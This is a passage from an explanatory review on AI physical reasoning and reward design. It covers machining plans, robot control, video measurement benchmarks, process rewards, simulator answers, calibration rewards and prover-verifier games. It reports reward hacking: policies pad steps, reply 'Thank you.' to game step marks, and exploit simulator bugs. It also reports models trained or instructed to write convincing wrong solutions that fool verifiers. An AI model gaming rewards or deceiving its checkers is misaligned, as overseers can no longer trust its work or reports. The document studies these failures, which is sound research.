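$$\delta=\frac{FL^3}{3EI},\qquad I=\frac{\pi d^4}{64},$$

where $d$ is the rod's thickness and $E$ measures the stiffness of the material. For a plain brass rod 4.8 mm thick that sticks out 48 mm, a push of 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, moves the end by roughly 0.14 mm. If the rod stuck out by only three times its thickness, the same push would move it by 0.004 mm. Machinists have a rule of thumb that anything beyond three to one needs special care, and this part exceeds ten to one. The rod bends away from the tool, which then removes too little metal, and it can also vibrate rapidly against the tool. Machinists call this vibration chatter, and it ruins both the surface and the dimensions.

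When Karvonen asked about chatter directly, Gemini recommended a tailstock, a support that presses a point into the free end of the rod. Textbooks suggest this for long parts. But such a small end has little room for the point, and the tailstock has to push along the rod to hold it. A slightly off-centre push tends to bow a slender rod, which Karvonen compares to pressing on a stiff piece of spaghetti. The tailstock can therefore add to the bending it was meant to prevent.

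Karvonen learned a technique from mentors that looks wrong at first, in which the machinist starts with a bar about 19 mm thick, four times the finished thickness, and cuts it to size in a single deep pass. Because $I$ grows with the fourth power of thickness, the bar is 256 times as stiff as the finished rod. The tool starts at the free end and works towards the clamp, so it always cuts right beside the thick, uncut bar. With the several light passes that textbooks usually recommend, the tool would be pushing on an already thin rod after the first few passes.

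Other mistakes were smaller but could still spoil the part. Gemini sometimes treated spot drilling as optional, but without the starting dimple that a spot drill makes, a thin drill tends to slide off a curved surface. Gemini also often suggested spot drills so wide that they would hit a nearby step in the rod before centring the hole. In some plans, it measured positions from the rough end of the raw bar, which would put later features in the wrong place.

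Some of these errors are more certain than others. Anyone with the drawing can confirm that the sleeve covers the hole, but the tailstock is a matter of judgement, and Karvonen expects that even the right process would take some trial and error. The test also involved only one part and one judge, with no count of errors. Karvonen's overall impression was of "someone who can parrot textbook knowledge" without understanding it. The test illustrates how a plan can read well and still fail, but it can't show why this happens.

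### What newer models can machine

The closest later test is *MillBill* (2026), which introduces a machining system of that name and compares it with frontier models. The researchers took 100 parts from a public library, 90 of which need cutting from more than one side. They gave each model the exact computer design instead of a picture, along with the raw block, the material and a list of tools. The models could write and run their own code, but received no feedback on their programs. A simulator then carried out the cuts and measured how much of the finished surface lay within 0.1 mm of the design:

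| Method | Surface within 0.1 mm |
|---|---|
| Uncut block | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 writing its own programs | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra writing its own programs | 94.3% |
| MillBill without its language model | 97.0% |
| MillBill | 97.4% |

This is a large advance on 2025, when Karvonen could not get a sound plan even in words. The remaining errors are mostly too large to be a matter of fine precision. Relaxing the tolerance to 0.5 mm raised GPT-6 Astra's score only to 95.6%, so about three quarters of its faulty surface was off by more than half a millimetre. *MillBill* attributes the models' errors mainly to mistakes in converting coordinates when the part lies on its side and in allowing for the size of the tool. On one part that needed six set-ups, only 1.1% of the surface from GPT-6 Astra's program was within tolerance.

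The average also makes the models look slightly better than they are. A part with 6% of its surface wrong may well be scrap, particularly if the tool has cut too deep, because the lost metal can't be put back.

More importantly, the simulator doesn't model clamps, bending or vibration, which account for most of what went wrong in Karvonen's test. A slender rod would stay straight under the simulated tool, and a drill would pass through the place where the sleeve should be, so Gemini's blocked hole could get full marks. This probably also explains why the language model adds so little to MillBill. The rest of the system already generates the tool paths from standard practice, and a better way to hold the part wouldn't raise the score. The results show that frontier models have become much better at the geometry of machining, but not whether they now notice problems with clamping or vibration.

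### Robots at different levels of control

Plans for robots are easier to test, because someone can carry them out and watch. In *Claude plays robotics*, an Anthropic study, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) let language models control simulated robots in several ways. These ranged from choosing each small movement to giving general directions to a pretrained policy, a separate neural network already trained to make a robot walk or move an arm.

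| What the model controls | Results |
|---|---|
| Each movement of a robot arm's hand | Completes 0% to 5.5% of kitchen tasks |
| The joints of a legged robot, through a program it writes | Balances a four-legged robot for nearly two seconds but never gets a humanoid to stand up |
| The speed and direction of a robot that can already walk | Scores up to 54 out of 100 on navigation tasks |
| A pretrained arm policy, whose suggestions it can accept or change | Does far better than with direct control, but worse than the policy alone |

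Newer models improved most consistently at the higher levels. When they controlled the arm directly, they reached, touched and grasped objects more often, but rarely finished the task. Claude Mythos Preview, the best at direct control, sometimes did worse than older models at supervising the arm policy because it overrode good suggestions. But on three new tasks that the policy could never complete alone, Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed in a substantial share of attempts. Berman and colleagues paused the legged robots' simulator while the models were thinking, so those results are better than a real robot would achieve. But they tested models from before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so current models may do better.

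In one trial with a real four-legged robot, a reasonable-sounding explanation led to a bad action. The researchers had drawn a crosshair at the centre of the camera image to help Claude Opus 4.6 steer. The model noticed a small rubbish bin to the left of the crosshair and concluded that it was safe to go on, and a person reading only that explanation might have accepted it. But the bin was directly in front of the robot, which walked into it, caught a leg on it and dragged the bin for a couple of metres.

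### Measuring or answering from expectation

A model that misjudges a rubbish bin may be measuring badly or hardly measuring at all. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with short videos of moving objects. Each question gives one fact, such as the size of a ball, and asks for another quantity, such as its speed. If a pool ball 57 mm wide spans 19 pixels, each pixel covers 3 mm. A ball that crosses 400 pixels in a second is therefore moving at 1.2 metres per second. The same method works for any object in the plane of the picture.

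The score gives partial credit, so an answer 25% off gets 70 points out of 100 and one 45% off gets 50. The best model, GPT-5.1, scored 53.1, while human participants, who had to judge by eye, scored 55.6. For 161 questions, the researchers then either removed the video or multiplied the supplied fact by a factor between 0.001 and 700, which changes the correct answer by the same factor.

| Model | Video and true fact | Fact without video | Video and altered fact |
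|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9 | 46.1 | 29.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 56.1 | 39.0 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.1 | 37.2 | 34.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 47.5 | 44.3 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5 | 34.2 | 50.8 | 29.6 |

Without the video, GPT-5.1 lost 17 points, or 30% of its score, so the video helped it. Li and colleagues call the losses without video modest. GPT-5.1 kept the other 70% of its score by guessing from typical sizes and speeds. GPT-5 scored higher without the video.

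Results from questions with altered facts are harder to interpret. Stanford HAI's *AI Can't Do Physics Well* (2026) describes one example in which the researchers gave a car's length as 6,000 metres and asked for its width. A model that measured would give an absurdly large width, as the question requires. But a model might also reasonably treat the length as a typing error, so a low score doesn't prove that it can't measure.

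The researchers also had models work in steps, estimating the object's size in pixels, then the scale, then the answer. Eighteen of the 21 models did worse than when they answered directly, and Qwen3-VL-32B's score fell from 50.1 to 23.1. An error in an early step carries through to the end, so a response can look like a measurement but be less accurate than a guess.

In *ChronoPhyBench*, Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that video mattered even less for ordinary multiple-choice questions about physical events. GPT-5.4 got 98.2% right with the video and 95.0% without it, so most of the answers could evidently be worked out from the wording. When GPT-5.4 had to pick the next frame of a video from six images, which is harder to do from text, it was right only 37.5% of the time. GPT-5.5 got 70.5% on that task, but only 40.5% when it had to put four later frames in order.

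GPT-5.4 made some use of the video. It still got 93.7% right on another set of questions, whose text contradicted what the video showed, while three open Qwen and GLM models scored 28 to 46 points lower on that set than on the ordinary questions. A model can apparently answer from expectation when that is enough and use the video more carefully otherwise. If so, a reward based on questions like the ordinary ones would do little to reinforce careful use of the video.

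### The right formula with the wrong numbers

*TriPhysBench* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can both find and use the quantities a problem needs. Its 410 questions cover 200 videos. For 228 of the questions, mostly about skilled activities such as bicycle repair, the model may have to measure something in the video. The other 182 state what happens but omit facts such as an object's mass, which the model has to look up. All six models tested could search the web and run code.

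The best of them, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 50.38% for its answers. This is an average with partial credit, so it doesn't mean that half of the answers were right. An AI judge marked the solutions separately, giving 25% of the weight to identifying the quantities, 25% to the formula, 30% to the derivation and 20% to the conclusion. By this measure, Gemini scored 68.6%. Here are some of the separate marks on the measurement questions:

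| Model | Final answer | Quantities | Formula | Derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43% | 42% | 93% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 43% | 49% | 90% | 63% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41% | 44% | 89% | 56% |
| InteractiveOmni-4B | 37% | 35% | 82% | 50% |

The models nearly always knew which formula to use, as one would expect now that the best of them solve most textbook problems. They had much more trouble with what to put into it. One question imagines that a bicycle wheel drops 1.67 metres and that all of its energy goes into spinning. If the wheel is a thin hoop of diameter $d$, the spin rate is

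$$\omega=\frac{\sqrt{8gh}}{d}.$$

The question specifies a cruiser bicycle. Its standard rim is 559 mm across, which gives 20.5 radians per second. Qwen3.5-4B set up the physics correctly but used 29 inches, a mountain bike size, and got 15.5 radians per second. A rubric reward could give that answer most of the marks.

Sun and colleagues then trained three Qwen models on 300 of the questions, using complete solutions that included the web searches and calculations. Each model attempted the questions without seeing the answers, and the researchers kept only solutions that used a tool and came close to the right answer, within about 3% for a single number. Another language model rewrote the final explanations to state the quantities and steps, without changing the result. The researchers fine-tuned the models on these solutions, then trained them with DPO, which learns directly from comparisons.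 In each pair, the preferred solution had a nearly correct answer and a good mark from the judge, while the rejected one had a poor answer or none.

The test used 110 questions about videos that the models hadn't trained on. The largest model's answer score rose from 49.4% to 58.2%, a relative gain of 17.7%, and the two smaller models improved by about 8 points each. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 59.1% on the same questions without this training. Each model was trained only once and the test was small, but chance is a less likely explanation because all three models improved by similar amounts.

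In the largest model, fine-tuning raised the solution score from 67.8% to 70.5% but left the answer score at 49.4%. Its explanations improved, perhaps because the rewritten examples taught it to state its quantities and formulas more clearly. The answer score rose only after DPO, which selected for correct answers as well as good explanations. In the smaller models, fine-tuning improved both scores. The researchers didn't train a model on the judge's marks alone, so the experiment can't show the effect of rewarding only good explanations.

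### Four causes of a failed plan

A failed plan is rarely enough to identify the cause of the failure, since different causes could produce the same written plan. Gemini might have aimed the drill at the sleeve because it misread where the hole was, had never learned how machinists hold such parts, lost track of the sleeve as the block turned, or had been rewarded in training for plans that merely sounded right.

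If models fail because they misread the image, an exact description of the scene should remove the error. Karvonen came close to testing this by looking at attempts in which Gemini had described the part fairly well, and the plans still failed. In *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach gave models the exact coordinates of every block in a building task, and Claude Opus 4.6 still tried to put blocks where others already stood. Misreading therefore can't explain every failure, but it does explain some, because Berman and colleagues found that older Claude models controlled the robot arm better when text descriptions replaced the images. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse with text, which suggests they had been getting useful detail from the images.

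Missing craft knowledge is a plausible explanation in the case of the thick brass bar. Karvonen points out that machinists learn such things from mentors and experience and seldom write them down. Researchers could test this explanation by stating the missing technique for a random half of the parts and checking whether the corresponding error disappears for those parts. None of these studies did that. Gemini's tailstock plan suggests that naming the danger isn't enough, but Karvonen didn't name the solution, so we don't know whether that would have helped. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models for Accurate, Explainable Manufacturing Process Planning* (Hoang, 2025) proposes a system that gives models machining knowledge drawn from documents. This should help with cutting speeds and tool sizes, but it can't supply techniques that nobody has recorded.

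Errors from poor spatial reasoning should persist even when the model has the exact geometry and all the necessary rules, and they should get worse as the part turns or the view changes. The errors in *MillBill* fit this well, since the models had the full design and mostly went wrong on the sideways set-ups. Another sign of poor spatial reasoning is that small aids to orientation help a lot. When Berman and colleagues gave models a cursor that reports which object it is pointing at and how far away it is, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten robot-arm tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Telling walking robots their compass heading also helped every model, whereas most extra images didn't. But the cursor supplies a measurement as well as a position, so its effect could partly come from better perception.

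One building task shows how hard it is to separate spatial reasoning from other abilities. The model has to balance two cubes side by side on top of a third, forming a T. Each cube is 4 cm wide, so the centre of each upper cube lies exactly above an edge of the lower one, and a slight nudge tips it off. Turning the lower cube by 45 degrees solves this, because its corners then reach 2.8 cm from the middle and the upper cubes' centres, at 2 cm, have support beneath them. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that the cube had slid off but concluded that the two upper cubes might steady each other. Ghugare and colleagues blame a lack of exploration more than a lack of spatial skill, because the model kept choosing actions that seemed likely to work immediately and seldom tried one just to learn from it.

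The role of rewards is the hardest to establish, and none of these studies ran the clearest test of it. That test would train two copies of one model to write machining plans. The first would be rewarded by a judge who only reads the plan, and the second by a check that includes the clamps and the stiffness of the part. If both copies read drawings and answered questions about craft and geometry equally well, but the first planned more holes that the tool couldn't reach, the reward would be the likely cause.

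In the building tasks, the model wrote notes for its own next attempt, and Ghugare and colleagues thought one set was "performative", designed to look thorough to a human reader. The notes listed five lessons, most of them minor, and left out the need for a counterweight or temporary support. Training on human preferences could encourage notes like that, but so could imitating the many tidy reports on the web. Only one model wrote notes, and its training was already finished, so nobody can tell whether the habit appeared during reward training.

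A bad plan can have more than one cause. If a model lacks information about the thick bar, a reward for plausible plans didn't cause that lack, but it may have taught the model to recommend a tailstock confidently instead of expressing uncertainty. If so, supplying the missing information would fix this plan, but the model would still tend to give confident recommendations when it lacks other information.

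### Are quick rewards possible for physical work?

Karvonen doubted that physical skills would improve as fast as programming had. A program gives its result in seconds, and a mistake usually costs nothing. In physical work, badly applied waterproofing may take years to cause rot, and a faulty part may show up only as a slightly higher failure rate. Practice is also expensive. Karvonen caused thousands of dollars of damage while learning, and said a single mistake can cost hundreds of thousands.

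But Karvonen also gave reasons why progress could be quick. AI developers hadn't yet put much effort into physical tasks. They could generate practice data with simulators, which already handle most machining operations well, though many other manufacturing processes lack good ones. And AI systems that do AI research might find ways to learn from much less data.

So far, the argument about rewards is best supported for the errors that made Karvonen's case memorable. *MillBill* plans, simulates and corrects a part in 16 minutes on average, so geometry can clearly be checked fairly quickly. It has no comparable check for whether a clamp blocks the drill or a thin rod bends, and a developer who trained on the geometric score alone would give full credit to plans with both faults. Delayed failures such as rot are still as hard to score as before.

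Some evidence also supports Karvonen's reasons for optimism. Sun and colleagues got useful gains from 300 questions with checkable answers, far fewer than the "massive amounts" of data Karvonen associates with progress in coding. In Anthropic's study, models also designed rewards and trained their own robot controllers, a small version of the automated researcher Karvonen had in mind. GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview consistently trained the best controllers for legged robots within a four-hour limit, although none could make the humanoid stand up.

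The general-purpose models in that study had no special robotics training, yet newer ones were usually better at steering robots, so physical ability can improve somewhat without a reward for physical results. The gains were least reliable in tasks where the model had to control forces and contact directly. Written explanations are also least useful as a check in those tasks.

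## Rewards based on checked steps and physical outcomes

A plan for a brass part or a robot's next move can read well and still fail, so a developer may want a reward that a model can't earn through good wording. Repairing the preference data only reduces how much the reward favours style, and rewarding reasoning that affects the answer doesn't ensure that the reasoning is correct. Researchers have tried four remedies that are more direct: grading each step, using a simulator or a physical trial to determine the right answer, scoring the model's stated confidence, and training the model to write explanations that a weaker model can check.

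### Marking each step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, not only the end. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people label steps in solutions to mathematics problems as right or wrong, and published the labels as a training set called PRM800K. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that early studies mostly used process reward models to choose among finished solutions, judging each by its lowest-scoring step. This worked better than a majority vote or a reward model that scores only the whole solution. Cheng and colleagues trained their own process reward model on PRM800K. When it chose among 1,024 solutions to each problem in the MATH set, it picked a correct one 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote and 42.4% for a single attempt.

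Using such a model to train a policy is harder. In the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) find no clear advantage for process rewards in reinforcement learning. Rewarding only the outcome sometimes works better.

The closest test in physics is by Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Reason, Reward, Refine*. They worked with four small models of 1 to 3.8 billion parameters and first fine-tuned each on 2,494 worked problems. The model then attempted a problem, and GPT-4o compared the attempt with a reference solution, found the first wrong step and put the error into one of three classes. A miscomprehension misreads what the problem gives or asks. A conceptual error applies the wrong law, or the right law where it doesn't hold. A calculation error spoils a correct set-up. Depending on the class, the model was told to reread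 the problem, shown relevant formulas or given the correct calculation, and it then revised its solution. The revision earned

$$r=\frac{e}{n+1},$$

where $n$ is the number of steps and $e$ is the position of the first wrong one. A solution with no errors earned 1. In a five-step solution, a mistake in step 2 therefore earns 0.33 and a mistake in step 5 earns 0.83.

These are the average scores on five physics benchmarks:

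| Model | Prompted to reason step by step | Given formulas while answering | Fine-tuned only | Step reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.1% | 53.3% | 41.0% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.5% | 41.1% | 37.5% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.8% | 51.2% | 44.0% | 64.4% |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 50.5% | 54.3% | 51.0% | 61.5% |

The gains are large, but the experiment can't show how much came from the reward. GPT-4o's feedback also contained useful physics, which the other methods lacked, and Jaiswal and colleagues did not test the reward without it. They also trained each model only once.

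Conceptual errors were the hardest to remove. As a share of wrong answers, they fell in both Llama models but rose from 38.6% to 66.1% in Qwen and from 50.8% to 56.7% in Phi. Since the models made fewer mistakes overall, a larger share doesn't necessarily mean more conceptual errors. On PhysicsQA, the benchmark used in the error analysis, Phi's conceptual errors fell from roughly 34% of all problems to 27%, while Qwen's rose from 27% to 33%. These figures are estimates, because the human reviewers classified errors only in solutions that followed the required format. If they are right, Qwen solved more problems after training but also misapplied the physics more often.

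Padding can also raise a solution's score under this formula. A five-step solution that goes wrong at step 3 earns 3/6, or 0.5. If five harmless restatements of the problem are added at the start, the same mistake comes at step 8 of 10 and the solution earns 8/11, or 0.73. The fixed seven-part format that the models had learned probably limited such padding.

### How policies exploit step marks

Policies learn to pad their solutions when a process reward model scores every step. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that training against such models produced unnecessary steps and nonsensical text. This happens partly because reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, so each additional step with a positive score raises the total.

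Consider a five-step answer to the pond question:

1. In the boat, the stone displaces its own weight of water, which is 5 litres.
2. On the bottom, it displaces its own volume.
3. A 5 kg stone has a volume of 5 litres.
4. The two amounts are therefore equal.
5. So the water level stays the same.

Step 3 is false, because the volume is 2 litres, but the last two steps follow from it. Suppose a process reward model gives 0.9 to each step that is true or follows from the previous ones, and −0.8 to the false one. Cheng and colleagues propose replacing the sum with the minimum, so that the worst step determines the credit. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the lowest mark, and the steps after it get nothing:

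| Step | Mark | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.8 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.9 | −0.8 |
| 3 (false) | −0.8 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Under the sum, even the false step gets positive credit, because two well-marked steps follow it. The whole answer totals 2.8, slightly more than the 2.7 for a correct derivation in three steps. Adding three true but irrelevant remarks about Archimedes would raise it to 5.5. Under the minimum, the correct derivation scores 0.9 and the wrong one −0.8, however many remarks the policy adds. (Training also subtracts a baseline from these credits, but that doesn't repair the ranking.)

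Cheng and colleagues compared the two methods by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems. With the sum, training collapsed by step 25. The process reward model gave high scores to preliminary thinking, so the policy learned to write that and leave out the solution, which might have lowered its score. With the minimum, the policy averaged 49.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 39.5% before training and 48.3% with a final-answer reward. It also matched the final-answer reward's accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% as many training steps.

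Using the minimum only delayed the exploitation. At about step 270, the policy started to give irrelevant replies such as "Thank you.", or no reply at all. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave "Thank you." a high score even though no solution followed. Because the reply had only one step, that score was also its minimum. Another version of the training subtracted a baseline that penalised solutions with more steps, and the policy learned to put everything into one very long step.

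Adding a final-answer reward for a tenth of the problems largely prevented this and raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of that lead came from a single set of 40 problems, though the mixture also did best with two other starting models. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes another solution, for agents that edit videos. When the process reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising while the outcome reward fell. Reducing the weight to zero partway through training kept the early guidance and lessened the later decline.

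Neither the sum nor the minimum helps if the false step gets a high score. In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) describe a process reward model that gave 0.973 to a step requiring a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5. They attribute such errors to features like step length and stock phrases, which accompany high scores in the training data. A process reward model can therefore have the same bias towards style as one that scores whole responses. If it gave 0.9 to step 3 of the pond answer, the minimum would be 0.9.

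### Answers from a simulator

A physics simulator can supply correct answers without anyone marking solutions. In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026), Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues built random scenes of blocks, pulleys, springs and similar parts in the simulator MuJoCo. A program described each scene in words and asked, for example, how fast a block was moving after three seconds. The policy earned a reward if its answer was within 5% of the simulator's value.

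They trained five Qwen models this way, without any problems written by people, and the practice on simulated scenes carried over to written physics. On 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad, scores rose by 4 to 8 points, including from 19.8% to 25.2% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and from 35.6% to 40.0% for the stronger Qwen3-30B. On mechanics questions from an Indian entrance exam, the same Qwen2.5 model rose from 34.4% to 52.3%.

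Some of the gain may come from practising calculation in general. Training the smallest model on mathematics problems raised its olympiad score from 5.7% to 10.0%, while training it on simulated physics instead raised the score to 13.2%. Among models with 32 billion parameters, two that other teams had trained on mathematics scored 24.7% and 25.5%, about the same as the one trained on the simulator.

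This reward still checks only the final answer, so it can reinforce bad physics that gives the right number. Prabhudesai and colleagues tried to remove questions that allow this. In one example, a block rests on a movable wedge, but treating the two as a single object gives the same answer. To find such questions, they removed one part of the scene at a time, or locked a joint, and ran the simulation again. They discarded any question whose answer stayed the same, about 15% of the total.

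The smallest model scored 13.2% on the olympiad problems when it trained on filtered questions, nearly double the 7.1% it scored when it trained on unfiltered ones. This is some of the most direct evidence that rewarding answers from oversimplified physics makes a model worse at physics, because the researchers changed which questions earned the reward and measured the result. But it is a single comparison on one small model, and the 6-point difference amounts to fewer than five of the 77 problems.

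Simulator errors are less dangerous here because the policy only answers questions and can't change the simulated scene. An error becomes a wrong entry in the answer key, which the policy might learn to reproduce. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that blocks sometimes hit a pulley or fell off a surface, events the written description didn't mention, so they cut each recording at the first sudden jump in acceleration. The larger limitation is that the scenes are almost all mechanics.

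### Acting in a simulator or the real world

A policy that acts inside the simulator can search for the simulator's errors and exploit them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a case from 2020, in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The hiders learned to build forts out of blocks, and the seekers learned to exploit a physics bug that let them "surf" on boxes to get past the forts. The agents had already exploited another bug, and fixing it didn't stop them from finding more.

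A less spectacular error can do the same damage to a robot. Suppose a robot arm has to lift the 5 kg stone out of the boat between two fingers, and the reward favours a gentle grip. The fingers hold the stone by friction, so each has to press with a force $N$ such that

$$2\mu N\ge mg,$$

where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction and $mg$ is the stone's weight, about 49 newtons. If the simulator sets $\mu$ to 0.8, a force of 31 newtons is enough, and training will push the policy towards that force because it earns the most reward. If the real value is 0.5, each finger has to press with 49 newtons, and the robot drops the stone. A policy that had never optimised its grip might well have squeezed hard enough.

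*An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) lists friction, delays, motor response, lighting, textures and sensor noise as things that simulators commonly get wrong. (Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction and output a robot's movements.) Some training in simulation still transfers to real robots. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) combines reinforcement learning in a simulator with continued imitation of real demonstrations, which keeps the policy close to movements that work on the real robot. *VLA-Precision* (2026) reports that this method produced gains of 24% and 20% in real-world success. In a smaller test in *RLinf-VLA* (2025), a robot closed a drawer in 8 of 10 attempts both before and after reinforcement learning in simulation, although it moved more efficiently afterwards.

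Even a simulator with perfect physics needs a reward that describes the intended behaviour. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, covers systems in which a language model writes the reward for a simulated robot, trains a policy on it and revises the reward. In one comparison on humanoid tasks, a system that used only numerical results scored 0.47 for how well the behaviour matched the instructions, while one that also examined how the robot moved scored 0.70. GPT-4.1 gave these scores, and it may be an unreliable judge.

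Real trials avoid errors in simulated physics, but a badly placed sensor can still lead to rewards for the wrong behaviour, as with the camera whose view made a hand in front of an object look like a hand around it.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A final-answer reward gives 0 to every wrong answer, whether the model presented it as certain or as a guess. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 after its answer, and subtract the squared error of that confidence:

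$$R=c-(q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards).

| Answer | Stated at 90% | Stated at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Wrong | −0.81 | −0.25 |

A model that wrongly says the pond's level stays the same loses more than three times as much if it claims to be 90% sure as it does at 50%. Reward models that penalise hedging create the opposite incentive.

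It might seem that a model could do well by giving answers it knows are wrong and stating 0% confidence. But if an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2.$$

This is highest when $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting its real chance of being right. A logarithmic penalty, the other common way to score forecasts, does not guarantee this. Under it, an answer with an even chance of being right, stated at 50%, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer sure to be wrong, stated at 0%, would earn 0.

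The rule also helps when every answer in a GRPO group is wrong. If four of eight wrong pond answers state 90% confidence and the other four state 50%, the 50% answers get an advantage of +1 and the 90% answers get −1. With a final-answer reward, the model would learn nothing from that group.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked needed information. The boat example would have a similar gap if the owner never said that the "rock" was oak. On new questions of this type, the calibration error was 0.37 with a final-answer reward and 0.03 with RLCR. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%.

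They then tested the models on six unfamiliar sets of questions, covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science:

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Final-answer reward | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the final-answer reward, the model was wrong 46% of the time, so claiming near-certainty every time would give it an error of 0.46. RLCR halved the error, but a gap of 21 points is still large. The model's confidence was also only moderately informative. Given one right and one wrong answer, its confidence would be higher for the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

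Most of the improvement came from the reward. The model trained on final answers had an error of 0.46 on the unfamiliar questions, which fell only to 0.39 when it was asked to analyse its uncertainty. The RLCR model had an error of 0.26 even without the analysis.

RLCR's main weakness is that the model's confidence becomes less reliable on questions unlike those in training. On these questions, the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers in different attempts, as if it were 80% sure that the pond's level falls and 70% sure that it stays the same. After training on mathematics, a variant first fine-tuned on examples of uncertainty analysis was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.18 on unfamiliar questions, but its accuracy on them was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the fine-tuning. The reward also doesn't depend on the explanation, so "it falls, because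 the sinking stone presses the water down" earns 0.99 if the model states 90% confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method to confidence expressed during the reasoning, but uncertainty about an answer is still different from an error in the explanation.

### Explanations that a weaker model can check

The remaining approach trains the explanation itself. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the reward favoured arguments that a judge would accept. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, also reward convincing solutions, but only together with a check of the answer, and they keep retraining the judge on solutions written to fool it.

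When a model from the GPT-4 family was trained on school mathematics problems with a reward for correct final answers, its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the training went on.

In the game, a verifier, which is a much smaller model than the prover, first learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The prover then trains in two roles, which its prompt assigns. It earns reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong ones in the sneaky role. In the next round, a new verifier learns from the earlier solutions, including the sneaky ones, so the prover has to find new ways to fool it. A sneaky prover could get "the total displacement is conserved" past an early verifier, but later ones would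 have seen such phrases in wrong answers. A helpful prover would do better to write out that the stone's volume is 5 ÷ 2.5 = 2 litres, which even a weak verifier can check.

Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems correctly, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and many more were correct. Encouragingly, training against a small model helped human readers even though the reward never measured their judgments.

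The method depends on the verifier's size relative to the prover. It worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers. When the two were the same size, the verifier didn't become harder to fool, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The sneaky solutions also became subtler with each round, and people seemed to find them harder to judge, though that part of the study had design flaws. The same network writes both the correct and the sneaky solutions, so the finished prover has also been trained to write convincing wrong ones.

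Kirchner and colleagues use the term "legibility tax" for the loss of accuracy compared with a final-answer reward. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put this loss at about 20 percentage points, from 80% of answers correct to 60%. They avoid it by splitting the prover in two. A solver trains only for correct answers, and a translator learns to rewrite its solutions for the verifier without changing the answer. With much smaller models, the solver got 57.0% of school mathematics problems right, the solver and translator together got 56.9%, and an ordinary prover got only 22.3%. The ordinary prover could not reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of its lower score.

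When the prover is split, the translator writes the explanation after the solver has settled on an answer, so the explanation is strictly a justification. About 43% of the solver's answers were wrong, and the translator has to keep them. The reward penalises the translator for making wrong answers especially convincing, but Kim and Lee did not test the explanations on people, so we don't know whether readers could tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

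There is some evidence on harder science questions, though not from training. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the prover. It had the right answers to graduate-level questions but was instructed to argue for wrong ones, while the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned it as the verifier. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of 198 runs, or 9.1% when Sonnet's instructions added that the verifier was a smaller model and that its own defence should stay convincing. These rates are low, but Sonnet had never trained against Haiku, and a trained prover would probably find more weaknesses. A verifier can also keep its false positive rate low by rejecting many correct answers.

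### Choosing between them

The remedies check different things, so they can't simply replace one another:

| Remedy | What it checks | Main cost | Textbook problems | Everyday questions | Practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
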